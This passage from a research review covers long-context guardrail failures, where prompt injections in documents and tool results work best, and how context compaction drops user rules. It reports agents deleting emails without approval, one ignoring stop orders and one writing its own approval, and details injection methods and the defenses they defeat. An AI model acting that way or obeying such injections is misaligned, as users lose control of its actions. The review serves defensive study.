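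Explicit harm was easier to find than implicit harm, such as a slur-free remark that a group should go back where it came from. When Qwen2.5 judged sentences individually, it caught 87% of the explicitly offensive ones and 59% of the implicit ones, so implicit harm is harder to detect even without long context. The same pattern held in lists of 1,500 tokens. A positional test that uses only blatant examples will therefore make a classifier look better than it is.

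### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues examined the internals of six guardrails to see whether diluted attention causes the misses. They first measured attention to the harmful passage from the last input token, where the model produces its label. Averaged over all heads and layers, this attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words. The share of the text taken up by a passage of fixed size shrinks 128-fold over that range, so the models compensated for most, but not all, of the dilution.

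The researchers next subtracted each model's output score for "safe" from its score for "unsafe", so a positive margin means that the guardrail labels the text unsafe. In all six models, the margins on unsafe texts shifted toward "safe" as the padding grew. When copies of the harmful passage filled the text instead of padding, attention to harmful material was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and the margins showed no general decline.

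Chen and colleagues then checked how closely attention, margin and unsafe recall vary together. Six models at eight lengths gave them 48 data points. They used partial correlations, which measure how strongly two quantities are related after removing the part that a third quantity, here the logarithm of length, can predict:

| Pair | Correlation | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
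| Margin and unsafe recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and unsafe recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The figures fit a chain from attention to score to verdict, but they are weak evidence of causation. A strong correlation between margin and recall is expected, because the verdict depends almost entirely on whether the margin is above zero. Length also largely determines dilution in this design. After controlling for length, much of the remaining variation comes from differences between six models, which could have many causes. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with the chain but not proof of it.

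The top 5% of attention heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention to the harmful passage, depending on the model. To find heads that respond to harmful text at every length, the researchers divided each head's attention per token on the passage by its attention per token on the padding. They ranked the heads by this ratio at each length and kept the 5% with the best average rank. Most of these heads were between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers.

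The same heads already stood out in the general-purpose models that developers had turned into guardrails. Head rankings before and after guardrail training correlated at 0.74 or higher. At 32,768 words, however, the top heads' share of the attention to the passage was 8 to 20 points higher in the guardrails than in the original models. Guardrail training seems to strengthen heads that already retrieve relevant text, which may be why its effects depend on how well the original model handles long inputs.

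Two interventions provide more direct evidence. In texts of 8,192 to 32,768 words, Chen and colleagues hid all the padding and left only the harmful passage and the formatting visible. Unsafe recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%, so the padding was causing misses. The result doesn't show whether dilution or length was responsible, since hiding the padding removes both. When they hid the passage and left an equal amount of padding visible instead, recall fell to 24.0%. A low figure was inevitable with the harmful text hidden, but the guardrails still labeled nearly a quarter of these texts unsafe, so some of their successes on the full texts were probably luck.

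In the other intervention, the researchers multiplied the last token's attention to the harmful passage in the selected heads by 2, 4 or 8. Unsafe recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered recall slightly, so attention in the selected heads does affect the verdict. These gains are smaller than the 22 points from hiding the padding, but the intervention changed only one token's attention in a twentieth of the heads. The researchers did not test the same increase on a harmless passage, so extra attention may make an "unsafe" verdict more likely even when the passage is harmless.

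### Chunked detection and attention-head sharpening

If dilution causes misses, one remedy is to give the guardrail less text at a time. Chunked detection splits the input into segments of 64 to 512 words, runs the guardrail on each one, and labels the whole input unsafe if the guardrail flags any segment. A 100-word passage that makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text makes up about 40% of a 256-word segment. In the documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a classifier with a 512-token window, Meta advises users to split longer prompts and scan the segments in parallel.

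The other remedy, attention-head sharpening, leaves the text whole and divides the selected heads' attention scores by a temperature below 1 before the softmax. This widens the gaps between high and low scores. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between a passage's score and the padding's, which greatly raises the passage's share of attention under the earlier dilution formula. Sharpening only helps if the heads already score the harmful passage above the padding, so the method uses heads chosen for that property.

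Chen and colleagues combined each remedy with a lookup table that selects the remedy's settings based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. The guardrail first classifies the whole text, and an "unsafe" label at that stage is final. The table below gives averages for six guardrails on held-out SafetyNIAH texts. F1 combines unsafe recall with precision, the fraction of "unsafe" labels that are correct.

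| Method | F1 | False alarms on safe texts | Tokens processed, relative to one ordinary call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail alone | 64.9 | 16.9% | 1 |
| With chunked detection | 82.0 | 29.4% | 1.4 to 2.9 times |
| With sharpening | 76.4 | 21.9% | 1.5 to 1.8 times |

Chunking helped most when the guardrails performed poorly without it. At 32,768 words, the average F1 was 40 for the guardrails alone, 56 with the best fixed sharpening setting, and 79 with routed chunking. Guardrails that were already robust gained little. Over five benchmarks, PolyGuard's average score didn't improve with chunking, while NemotronGuardV3's rose by 40 points. The lookup table matters less than the basic method. A single fixed chunk size raised the five-benchmark average from 61.8 to 82.2, and routing brought it to 83.6.

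Like split-softmax, sharpening requires access to the model's internals. Chunking works with almost any guardrail, but its extra false alarms may be unacceptable. Its F1 score looks favorable because more than half of the SafetyNIAH texts are unsafe. Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful. If chunking also raises this service's false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, it would produce about 12,500 extra false alarms and catch at most a few dozen more harmful inputs. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms than the benchmark samples, many of which deliberately resemble harmful text, but the extra false alarms would still greatly outnumber the additional harmful inputs caught.

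### How false alarms add up

The problem comes from labeling an input unsafe whenever any chunk is. If a guardrail wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability p, and its errors on different chunks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in N chunks is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A guardrail with a 1% false-alarm rate per chunk may look excellent on short text, but it would flag about 72% (1 − 0.99¹²⁸) of harmless inputs that are 128 chunks long. This assumes that one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole input and that false alarms are independent across chunks. Keeping the rate for the whole input at 1% would require a rate per chunk below 0.008%.

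Chen and colleagues measured the increase directly, without the lookup table. The number of chunks is in parentheses.

| Chunk size | 256-word text | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 words | 22% (4) | 44% (64) | 64% (256) | 75% (512) |
| 128 words | 18% (2) | 35% (32) | 49% (128) | 58% (256) |
| 256 words | 14% (1) | 28% (16) | 39% (64) | 45% (128) |
| 512 words | 14% (1) | 22% (8) | 30% (32) | 35% (64) |

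At 128 chunks, the measured false-alarm rate was 45% to 49%, well below 72%, even though these guardrails flagged 14% of safe texts that fitted in one chunk. The main reason is probably that each text contains one benchmark sample, which may be borderline, padded with Wikipedia text from which the researchers had removed anything a guardrail flagged. If errors are independent, the rise from 14% to 45% corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% for each added chunk. Nobody filters real documents this way before a guardrail reads them, so the rate could rise faster in use.

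Larger chunks reduce false alarms but bring back some of the dilution. Another option is to set the flagging threshold on whole inputs. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* with a probe, a small classifier that reads the assistant model's internal activations at every token. They chose thresholds that flagged no more than 5% of harmless validation sessions at any point. On new sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. It flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens.

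The probe's detection still declined as more text came before a chunk. Alfano and colleagues caution that length may not be the only cause, because the long and short sessions also differed in content.

A probe classifies a text by combining its scores for many tokens. Some ways of combining them dilute the signal from a harmful passage, and others raise false alarms. Kramár and colleagues trained several probes on short prompts. One that took an attention-weighted average over the whole text missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Another averaged scores within ten-token windows and used the highest average, which cut misses on long attacks to 3%, with false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. A third added up the highest token score from each of 20 heads. It missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Training the first design on long prompts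 reduced its misses to 1.3%, with 1.2% false alarms, but required 22 times the computing resources.

### Harm that spans several chunks

Chunked detection relies on at least one chunk looking harmful by itself. This fails when harm arises only from a combination of passages, as with the inferred objectives that Fu and colleagues tested. If each part looks innocent and falls in a different chunk, the guardrail can label every chunk correctly and still miss the harm. Overlapping chunks help when a boundary cuts a passage in two, but not when the parts are thousands of words apart.

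Splitting text into chunks can also remove the context that makes a passage acceptable. If a guardrail receives only a 128-word chunk of a court judgment, it may mistake a quoted threat for a real one, which adds to the false alarms.

SafetyNIAH can't measure how often chunking misses harm spread across a text, because each of its unsafe samples is a single continuous passage. The routed version reads the whole text before splitting it, so it has some chance of catching such harm. But in the longest texts, that first reading missed most harmful passages, even when they were complete and in one place.

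The probe that Alfano and colleagues built updates a compact internal state with every token, so its score for the current passage can reflect earlier messages. The language model that labeled its training data also judged each chunk in light of the preceding conversation, so it could label a step harmful even if the step looked routine in isolation. In one example, a user asks the assistant to destroy a company's financial records and presents this as the next step in a routine shutdown. The probe flagged both the request and the assistant's attempt to carry it out. Kimi K3, a general language model that was also given the text preceding each chunk, flagged neither.

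## Where an injected instruction has most effect

A guardrail that finds every harmful passage can still miss a prompt injection, because an injected instruction need not contain anything harmful. For example, an instruction in a résumé to shortlist the candidate contains no threat or dangerous information, and it does damage only if the model obeys it. Researchers measure how well injections work by the attack success rate, the fraction of trials in which the injected instruction achieves its aim.

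### Why position could matter

There are at least four reasons why the same injected text might work better in one place than another, and they predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Reasoning | Where injections should work best |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the answer | Models often favor recent text | At the end of the context |
| Separation from the user's request | The request has less influence on text far away from it | At the end if the request comes first, at the start if it comes last |
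| Prominence at the edges | Text at either end of a document gets more attention | At the start or end of a document |
| Earlier conclusions | After reading much of a document, the model treats the rest as content, not instructions | Near the start of a document |

The last explanation is plausible because the causal mask lets a document's opening affect how the model represents an instruction near the end, but not the reverse.

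The explanations are hard to separate in practice because, when the user's request comes before a document, the end of the document is both nearest to the answer and farthest from the request.

### Position in a document, a tool result and a task

Studies of prompt injection use "position" for three things. Within a document, it means how far into the text the injection starts. Within a tool result, it means the field that contains the injection, such as an email's sender, subject or message. Within an agent's task, it means the step at which the agent first encounters the injection, which is better called timing. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) uses "depth" for timing, so an injection at depth 3 arrives in the output of the third tool call.

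Suppose an agent makes 15 tool calls that each return 2,000 tokens, and the injection is in the last field of the first result. When the agent writes its second call, the injection is immediately before it. By the time the agent writes its final answer, the injection is about 28,000 tokens back, 6% of the way into the context. An injection late in its tool result can therefore be early in the full context.

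### Injections in long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The models had to review a scientific paper, screen a résumé, review a code change, or summarize an email thread and draft a reply. Each task had 100 synthetic documents. Six of the eight models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the others were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The most effective hand-written attack succeeded in 68% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. In an additional test, the newer GPT-5.6 averaged 61% over the four tasks, compared with 8% when the documents contained no injection.

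The position test covered only Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows attack success rates, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The intervals are calculated from the sample size of 100 and are not from the paper.

| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% (85–96) | 100% (96–100) | 100% (96–100) |
| Résumé screening | 100% (96–100) | 100% (96–100) | 100% (96–100) |
| Email summary | 62% (52–71) | 71% (61–79) | 70% (60–78) |
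| Code review | 53% (43–62) | 85% (77–91) | 87% (79–92) |

Position had a large effect only in code review. The email differences could be chance, and the attack worked so well on résumés that position could make little difference. In code review, the attack's success rose by 32 points when the instruction moved from the front of the document to the middle, but by only 2 more when it moved from the middle to the end. If nearness to the answer were the main cause, the two increases should have been closer in size.

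Moving the injection also changed which part of the document it was in. In a paper, for example, the front was the introduction, the middle the methodology and the end the conclusion. In a résumé, the end was a footnote. A model may give more weight to instructions in some of these places for reasons unrelated to how far into the context they appear.

### Why a defense failed in long documents

MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Liu and colleagues found that attacks on it succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on three benchmarks with short inputs. On their own synthetic documents, attacks succeeded 100% of the time for both paper review and résumé screening, 71% for code review and 40% for email. They did not test the larger 70B version, which may be more robust.

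To test whether length affected the attack's success, researchers gave the same model different amounts of the same paper, with the attack unchanged. The attack never succeeded when the model received only the abstract, but it succeeded in 2% of cases with the abstract and two sections, and in 78% with the full paper.

The last figure is doubtful because it equals the average over all four tasks, as do the figures for every other defense in the same row, while the separate results for paper review give 100%. The increase is very large either way. But Liu and colleagues also changed the task instruction for the shorter versions, asking for a judgment based only on the supplied sections. Nearly all of the increase came between the partial and the full paper, which is presumably also where the instruction changed. Length probably contributed to the failure, but this test doesn't show that it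 was the only cause.

Dilution alone doesn't explain the result either, because a longer paper should dilute the injection too. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found lower success rates in datasets with longer documents, although the datasets also differed in other ways. Dilution can make a defense fail only if the added text weakens the model's separation of trusted from untrusted text more than it weakens the injection. Liu and colleagues name dilution and position as possible causes but say their data can't distinguish them.

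The type of task and the attacker's aim also matter. The same defense allowed 40% of attacks on email and all attacks on papers. In code review, the simplest attack with no defense succeeded 97% of the time when the aim was a review with no comments, 75% when it was approval of the change, and 0% when it was a review with only minor comments. Many injections in the short benchmarks contain instructions for a separate task or action, whereas those in *LongPIBench* mostly bias the answer to the user's own question. A model trained to ignore unrelated commands might be less able to resist this kind of influence. But the defense blocked every attack with the same aim when the input was only an abstract, so the aim can't be the whole explanation.

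The comparison with the short benchmarks may also mix results from two attacks. Liu and colleagues say it uses one attack throughout, but their average for long documents matches their results for a stronger attack.

On real résumés, the attack succeeded in 42% of cases without a defense and 100% with MetaSecAlign. If long documents had only weakened the defensive training, the model should have been at most about as vulnerable as the original. The training may have changed how the model judges résumés or responds to claims in them, but nobody has tested this.

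### Conflicting results

Four other studies tested position in different settings. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 87 tasks averaging about 16 steps. They separately varied the step at which an agent encountered the injection and the field of the tool result that contained it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether text in a document could make an assistant save a false memory about its user. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) placed an instruction to run a script in the README files of software projects. Yin and colleagues asked models to choose the most relevant of several documents, one of which contained text promoting itself.

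| Source | What varied | Model and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Depth in a document | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 code reviews | 53% at the front, 85% in the middle, 87% at the end |
| Mou and colleagues | Timing | 87 tasks | Higher at earlier steps |
| Mou and colleagues | Field in a tool result | 87 tasks | Higher in later fields |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Depth in a document, under one defense | Kimi-K2.6, 100 documents | 6% (3–12) at the beginning, 53–61% inside, 3% (1–8) at the end |
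| Pulipaka and colleagues | Depth in a document, under one defense | GPT-5.5, 100 documents | 3% (1–8) at the beginning, 7–8% inside, 4% (2–10) at the end |
| Day and colleagues | Depth in a README, plain text | gpt-oss-120b, 10 projects | 8% at the beginning, 4% in the middle, 2% at the end |
| Day and colleagues | Depth in a README, text resembling a system message | gpt-oss-120b, 10 projects | 6% at the beginning, 7% in the middle, 20% at the end |
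| Yin and colleagues | Start or end of one of two documents | Qwen3-32B, 4,096 comparisons | 58% at the start, 95% at the end |
| Yin and colleagues | Start or end of one of two documents | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4,096 comparisons | 97% at the start, 84% at the end |

The memory results cover false memories about a user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances. For memories meant to change how an agent acts, Kimi-K2.6 showed the same pattern at lower rates, 12–16% inside the document and 0–2% at the edges. As in the *LongPIBench* table, the intervals in parentheses are calculated from the sample sizes and do not appear in the papers.

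If the 4,096 comparisons in the ranking results were independent, sampling error would be at most about 1.5 points. They include each pair of documents in both orders, so the real uncertainty is larger, but it is still far too small to explain why two models from the same family, with similar total size, respond in opposite ways to the same attack.

The README experiment is weaker evidence because its position test covered only ten projects and one model. In another test with the same model and ten projects, an instruction in the README succeeded in 25.7% of 1,000 sessions, more than at any position in the position test. This difference between the two tests is larger than most of the position effects. Day and colleagues did usefully separate reading an injection from following it, by counting how often the agent obeyed among sessions in which it had opened the file. Without that separation,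 a position can look safe only because the agent never reaches it. When they moved an injection into source files at different levels of a project's folders, success fell from 38% two levels down to 8.5% four levels down, partly because the agent opened fewer of the deeper files.

### Testing the explanations

The most broadly supported explanation is that an injection has more effect when it is closer to the answer. This fits the higher success rates in later fields of a tool result and many of the ranking results. Yin and colleagues also ran a full search pipeline in which every irrelevant document contained an injection. Among the 12 models whose rankings became clearly worse, injections at the end of the documents did more damage in 21 of 24 comparisons. For Llama-3.3-70B, a standard score for the quality of the top ten results fell from 0.73 to 0.30 with injections at the start and to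 0.07 with injections at the end.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested models that write compliance documents, also found that later injections succeeded more often. Injections succeeded in 73.2% of trials when they came at the end of the prompt and 57.0% when they were inside the source document. The difference may not be due only to how late the injection appears, because text outside the document may seem to have the user's authority.

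Nearness can't explain why Kimi-K2.6 resisted injections at the end of a document, why plain text in a README worked best at the beginning, or why many attacks succeed from the start of a document. Yin and colleagues found that Flan-T5, an older type of model whose encoder lets each token attend to both earlier and later text, resisted nearly all attacks. They suggest that it has less recency bias. But if recency were the main weakness of the other models, injections at the start should usually fail, and in Qwen3-32B they often succeeded. Flan-T5 was also trained differently, which could explain its resistance.

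Prominence at the edges is the explanation with the least support. None of the results in the table shows both edges beating the middle, and Kimi-K2.6 shows the reverse. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested six open models, apparently without a defense, and found that injections succeeded in 35% of 750 trials at the end of a document and 32% at random positions. In four of the models, failed injections at the end received more attention than those elsewhere, so the extra attention made little difference to the outcome.

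Successful injections tended to get more attention than failed ones in the same position. In Gemma-4-26B, injections at the end got 60% more attention on average when they succeeded. But GPT-OSS-20B never followed an injection, even though it gave them some attention. Attention may help an injection succeed without being enough on its own.

Day and colleagues favor the explanation that an agent's earlier conclusions shape how it reads later text. An agent that has read most of a README has already classed it as documentation, so it treats a late instruction as more documentation. Text that resembles a system message might break that assumption, which would explain why it worked best at the end. The agent sometimes called such text system instructions in its written reasoning, which supports part of this explanation. The explanation still needs a test that changes the preceding text while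 keeping the injection's depth and distance fixed.

Mou and colleagues found that injections worked better when the agent met them early in a task. This is compatible with the advantage of late text, because an injection is recent when the agent first reads it, whatever the step. An early injection then stays in the context for the rest of the task, which gives the agent more chances to act on it. An agent that meets an injection late may also have settled on a plan or nearly finished. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would need to give the agent the same number of steps after each injection.

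No study has isolated the effect of the distance between an injected instruction and the user's request. Doing so would require moving the request while keeping the injection the same distance from the answer. The experiments also rarely separate the effect of the injection's depth in the context window from the effect of the type of text around it, and the type of text may matter more.

### The kind of text around the injection

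In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved the same injected instruction among 36 kinds of sources, such as project files and entries in workplace applications. Their 30 tasks were long enough for an agent to use several sources. An agent running GPT-5.4 obeyed an unsafe instruction in project documentation 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same instruction in a code or data file. They call this the trust region effect, because agents seem to trust some parts of their environment more than others. The patterns differed between agents.

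*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that nearly all successful injections against Llama 4 Maverick were in the About section of a user's profile page. When the user's request directed agents to that section, the injection success rate rose from 52% to 59%. Directing them to other sections changed it little. The request can therefore change which part of a page is most dangerous, even if the text stays in the same place.

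Mou and colleagues also found that injected instructions succeeded more often when tools returned free-form text than when they returned structured data with labeled fields. This could affect their result for field order if the later fields more often held free text, such as comments or notes.

The best position for an injection is therefore hard to predict. Guo and colleagues found that even advanced models acting as attackers could not reliably choose the most effective placement. They also found that when an injection failed, the agent had usually ignored it rather than explicitly rejecting it. A low success rate at one position may mean only that the agent overlooked the instruction there.

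### Restating the task after untrusted text

If recent text has more influence, a developer can put trusted text after the untrusted document. The simplest version, known as the sandwich defense, repeats the user's request. A related defense puts markers around the document to show where it begins and ends.

Liu and colleagues found that neither did much on its own. The table shows attack success rates.

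| Benchmark | No defense | Request repeated | Boundary markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection (short) | 67% | 61% | 63% |
| InjecAgent (short) | 61% | 62% | 60% |
| AgentDojo (short) | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| *LongPIBench* | 98% | 96% | 96% |

Differences of a few percentage points mean little here because the paper's results are inconsistent. The results without a defense that underlie the 98% figure include success rates of 97% for email and 94% for code review, but elsewhere the paper reports 70% and 87% for what should be the same model and attack. Still, neither defense had a large effect in short or long inputs.

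Repeating the request may fail because it doesn't specify what to ignore. A model can review a paper as the user asked and still give it the score specified in the injection. That can't be the full explanation, because repetition also failed on short benchmarks where the injected task was unrelated to the user's request.

A specific reminder worked much better in some newer models. Pulipaka and colleagues put boundary markers around the document and, after it, added a rule against saving memories based only on the document's content. In a separate condition, they used no markers and put a similar rule before the document, at the end of the system prompt. The table shows how often the assistant saved the false memory in 500 trials. The last column shows results for an attack adapted to the defense.

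| Model | No defense | Rule before the document | Markers, and rule after the document | Same defense, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 69.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% | 78.8% | 67.4% |

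For GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, the rule before the document hardly helped, but the markers and the rule after the document together stopped about 95% of attacks. This is the strongest evidence here for putting a safety rule close to the answer, though the markers may have caused part of the improvement, so it isn't a clean test of position. The defense was also much less effective for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so developers can't assume it will work with a different model.

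The attack's success also depended on where the injection was. The adapted attack on Kimi-K2.6 succeeded in 3.2% of the 500 trials, close to the 3% measured with the injection at the end of the document. This suggests the main test also placed injections there. When Pulipaka and colleagues moved the same kind of attack inside the document, it succeeded more than half the time. The markers and the reminder may protect mainly the text next to them. Testing injections only at the end would have made the defense look almost perfect.

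The tests did not measure how this defense affects legitimate use. The ordinary requests to save a memory included no documents to put markers around. A strict reminder might also stop an assistant from saving something useful from a document when the user wants it saved.

Position may affect whether a model obeys an injection more than whether the injection can be detected. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on the activations of open models to recognize documents that contained an injection. The best probe for each model had an AUROC above 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Moving the injections from the end of the document to random positions changed these scores by less than 0.005. The probes were trained on only 125 documents and one family of attacks, so they may not recognize other kinds of injection.

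## What happens to constraints when old context is summarised

A long session eventually produces more text than the context window can hold, so the software running the model has to remove some of it. The usual method is compaction, which replaces the older text with a summary written by a model. That summary can omit a rule given early in the session.

### How compaction works

The software counts tokens and starts compaction at a set threshold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold for coding agents at 90–95% of the window. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, starts at 75% or earlier, according to its *Compaction* documentation.

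The software then sends the history to a model, often the one doing the task, with an instruction to summarise it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such prompts. Anthropic's default prompt calls for anything that will help the model continue, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned. It doesn't mention constraints. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has seven required headings, including one for the user's constraints and preferences.

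Finally, the summary replaces the older history. The system prompt usually stays, and many tools also keep the latest messages word for word. In tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries of 100,000-token histories were on average 182 times shorter than the histories themselves. They were about as long as summaries of 10,000-token histories, so a longer history leaves less room in the summary for each instruction.

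An early user instruction is at risk of being lost because it falls outside the recent messages that stay intact and is rarely needed for the next step of the task. The summarising model may not even receive it. OpenClaw limits the summariser's input to about 40,000 tokens. For longer histories, it reserves half of that space for the newest messages, a quarter for the user's older messages and a tenth for the oldest messages.

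Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that developers can replace the default summarisation prompt if it drops something they need. OpenAI's *Compaction* documentation describes the result as an encrypted item that people aren't meant to interpret, so users can't check it for a missing rule.

Losing a rule from the context is a different problem from having a rule there with too little influence. More attention to an underweighted rule can restore its effect, but a model can't attend to text that is gone. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, separated the two problems in GLM-5.1, using company policies such as a ban on emailing outsiders. The model never broke a policy that was visible in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the policy in 60% of trials when a summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put the policy back into the same summary.

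### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails anyway. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced with a description of her screenshots, she used her phone to repeatedly order the agent to stop, then ran to the computer hosting it. Fortune (2026) reported that the same workflow had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

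Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. Her explanation fits how compaction works, but these accounts rely on her posts and screenshots rather than the summary itself, which would show whether the instruction was missing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the event as reported and attributes the explanation to her.

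An instruction to be proactive may also have contributed. Yue had deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she might have missed something and hadn't worked that part out. The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after her orders to stop, which were still recent. The extent of the damage is also unclear, because Fortune reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the database entry describes an attempt to delete emails.

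### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues set up a similar situation with an agent running gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The agent had to suggest deletions and wait for approval. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it using the Pi prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

None of the 100 sessions contained a deletion before compaction, but 30 did afterward. When the scripted user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

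The 100 sessions came from 20 histories, each continued with five different phrases, so the experiment tested only 20 summaries. Five of them kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule and in 2 of the 25 where it included the rule. The experiment had no equally long sessions without compaction, so part of the increase could come from the agent being further into the task.

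The effect of restating the rule is better evidence, because the summary and inbox were the same in both conditions. But restating the rule didn't always work. In one failure, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it called the deletion tool while asking for confirmation. A summary can also change the goal. In one session, the task had become deleting promotional emails and spam, which a restated rule would contradict. The experiment had no software check that blocked deletions until the user approved them. Such a check would work whatever the summary contained.

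### How often summaries keep a constraint

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues created CONPACT, a test of side constraints, their term for user instructions about how to do a task that continue to apply later. They wrote 15 constraints, such as drafting emails without sending them, and added each one to the user's first message in 50 long histories from each of three datasets: WildChat (chats), Hermes Agent (tool use) and OpenResearcher (long research tasks). GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint and agreed with a human annotator on all 50 examples they both judged.

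The table shows the percentage of constraints that survived with seven of the eight compaction methods. The histories had about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini.

| Method | Hermes Agent | OpenResearcher | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
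| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The methods kept 17% of constraints on average across all datasets, but this average doesn't describe any particular system well. Two of the methods don't write summaries and kept almost no constraints. Summaries by the open models kept 9% on average, and those by GPT-5.4-mini kept 50%.

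WildChat was the hardest dataset. Its histories join about 128 separate conversations, so a constraint from the first one may look like part of a finished task. Naturally occurring constraints were preserved somewhat more often. In 126 coding sessions where the original task description contained a constraint, the best method kept 28.6% of them. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because the agents had sometimes repeated the constraint while working.

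### Location, length, repetition and wording

Constraints in later messages usually survived better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their being closer to the summarising instruction, which comes after the history. They tested this account by halving the histories to 50,000 tokens, which brings an early constraint much closer to that instruction but barely changes the distance for a late one. The table shows the percentage of constraints that gpt-oss-120b kept with the Pi prompt on Hermes Agent.

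| History length | First user message | Middle user message | Last user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 36 | 57 | 80 |
| 50,000 tokens | 59 | 70 | 81 |

The gain was largest for the earliest constraints and almost zero for the latest, as the account predicts. Halving the history also doubles the constraint's share of the text, but it does so at every position, so if reduced dilution were the only cause, late constraints would probably have improved too. Early constraints had no advantage over middle ones, unlike in the original "lost in the middle" tests. This fits Veseli and colleagues' finding that early text loses its advantage when the window is more than half full, since these histories filled about 80% of a 128,000-token window.

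Wang and colleagues name Hermes Agent as an exception to the pattern and attribute this to its many tool calls and reasoning turns. The exception seems to apply when only the last five turns are kept, because the user's last message often comes before them. The summaries in the table, which come from the same dataset, show a strong advantage for later constraints. OpenResearcher can't be used to test the effect of location, because each history has only one user message.

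The length of the history had a large effect of its own. Retention on Hermes Agent reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. Compacting earlier might therefore improve retention each time, but it also means compacting more often.

Repeating a constraint at different points in a WildChat history improved retention quickly up to ten repetitions and hardly at all after about 30. More explicit wording helped a little. With the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly stated constraints on Hermes Agent, 22.0% of those marked as important, and 24.1% of those that also explicitly applied to the rest of the session. Rules about how to work, such as searching the web before answering, were generally the least likely to be kept.

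Changing the summarising prompt helped more. Adding an instruction to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention on WildChat from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B, but the summaries still omitted most constraints.

### From retention to behavior

CONPACT also measures whether a model obeys the constraint after compaction, mostly with questions that offer one compliant and one non-compliant action. Since a model may choose the compliant action without any constraint, Wang and colleagues define effective retention as

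ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

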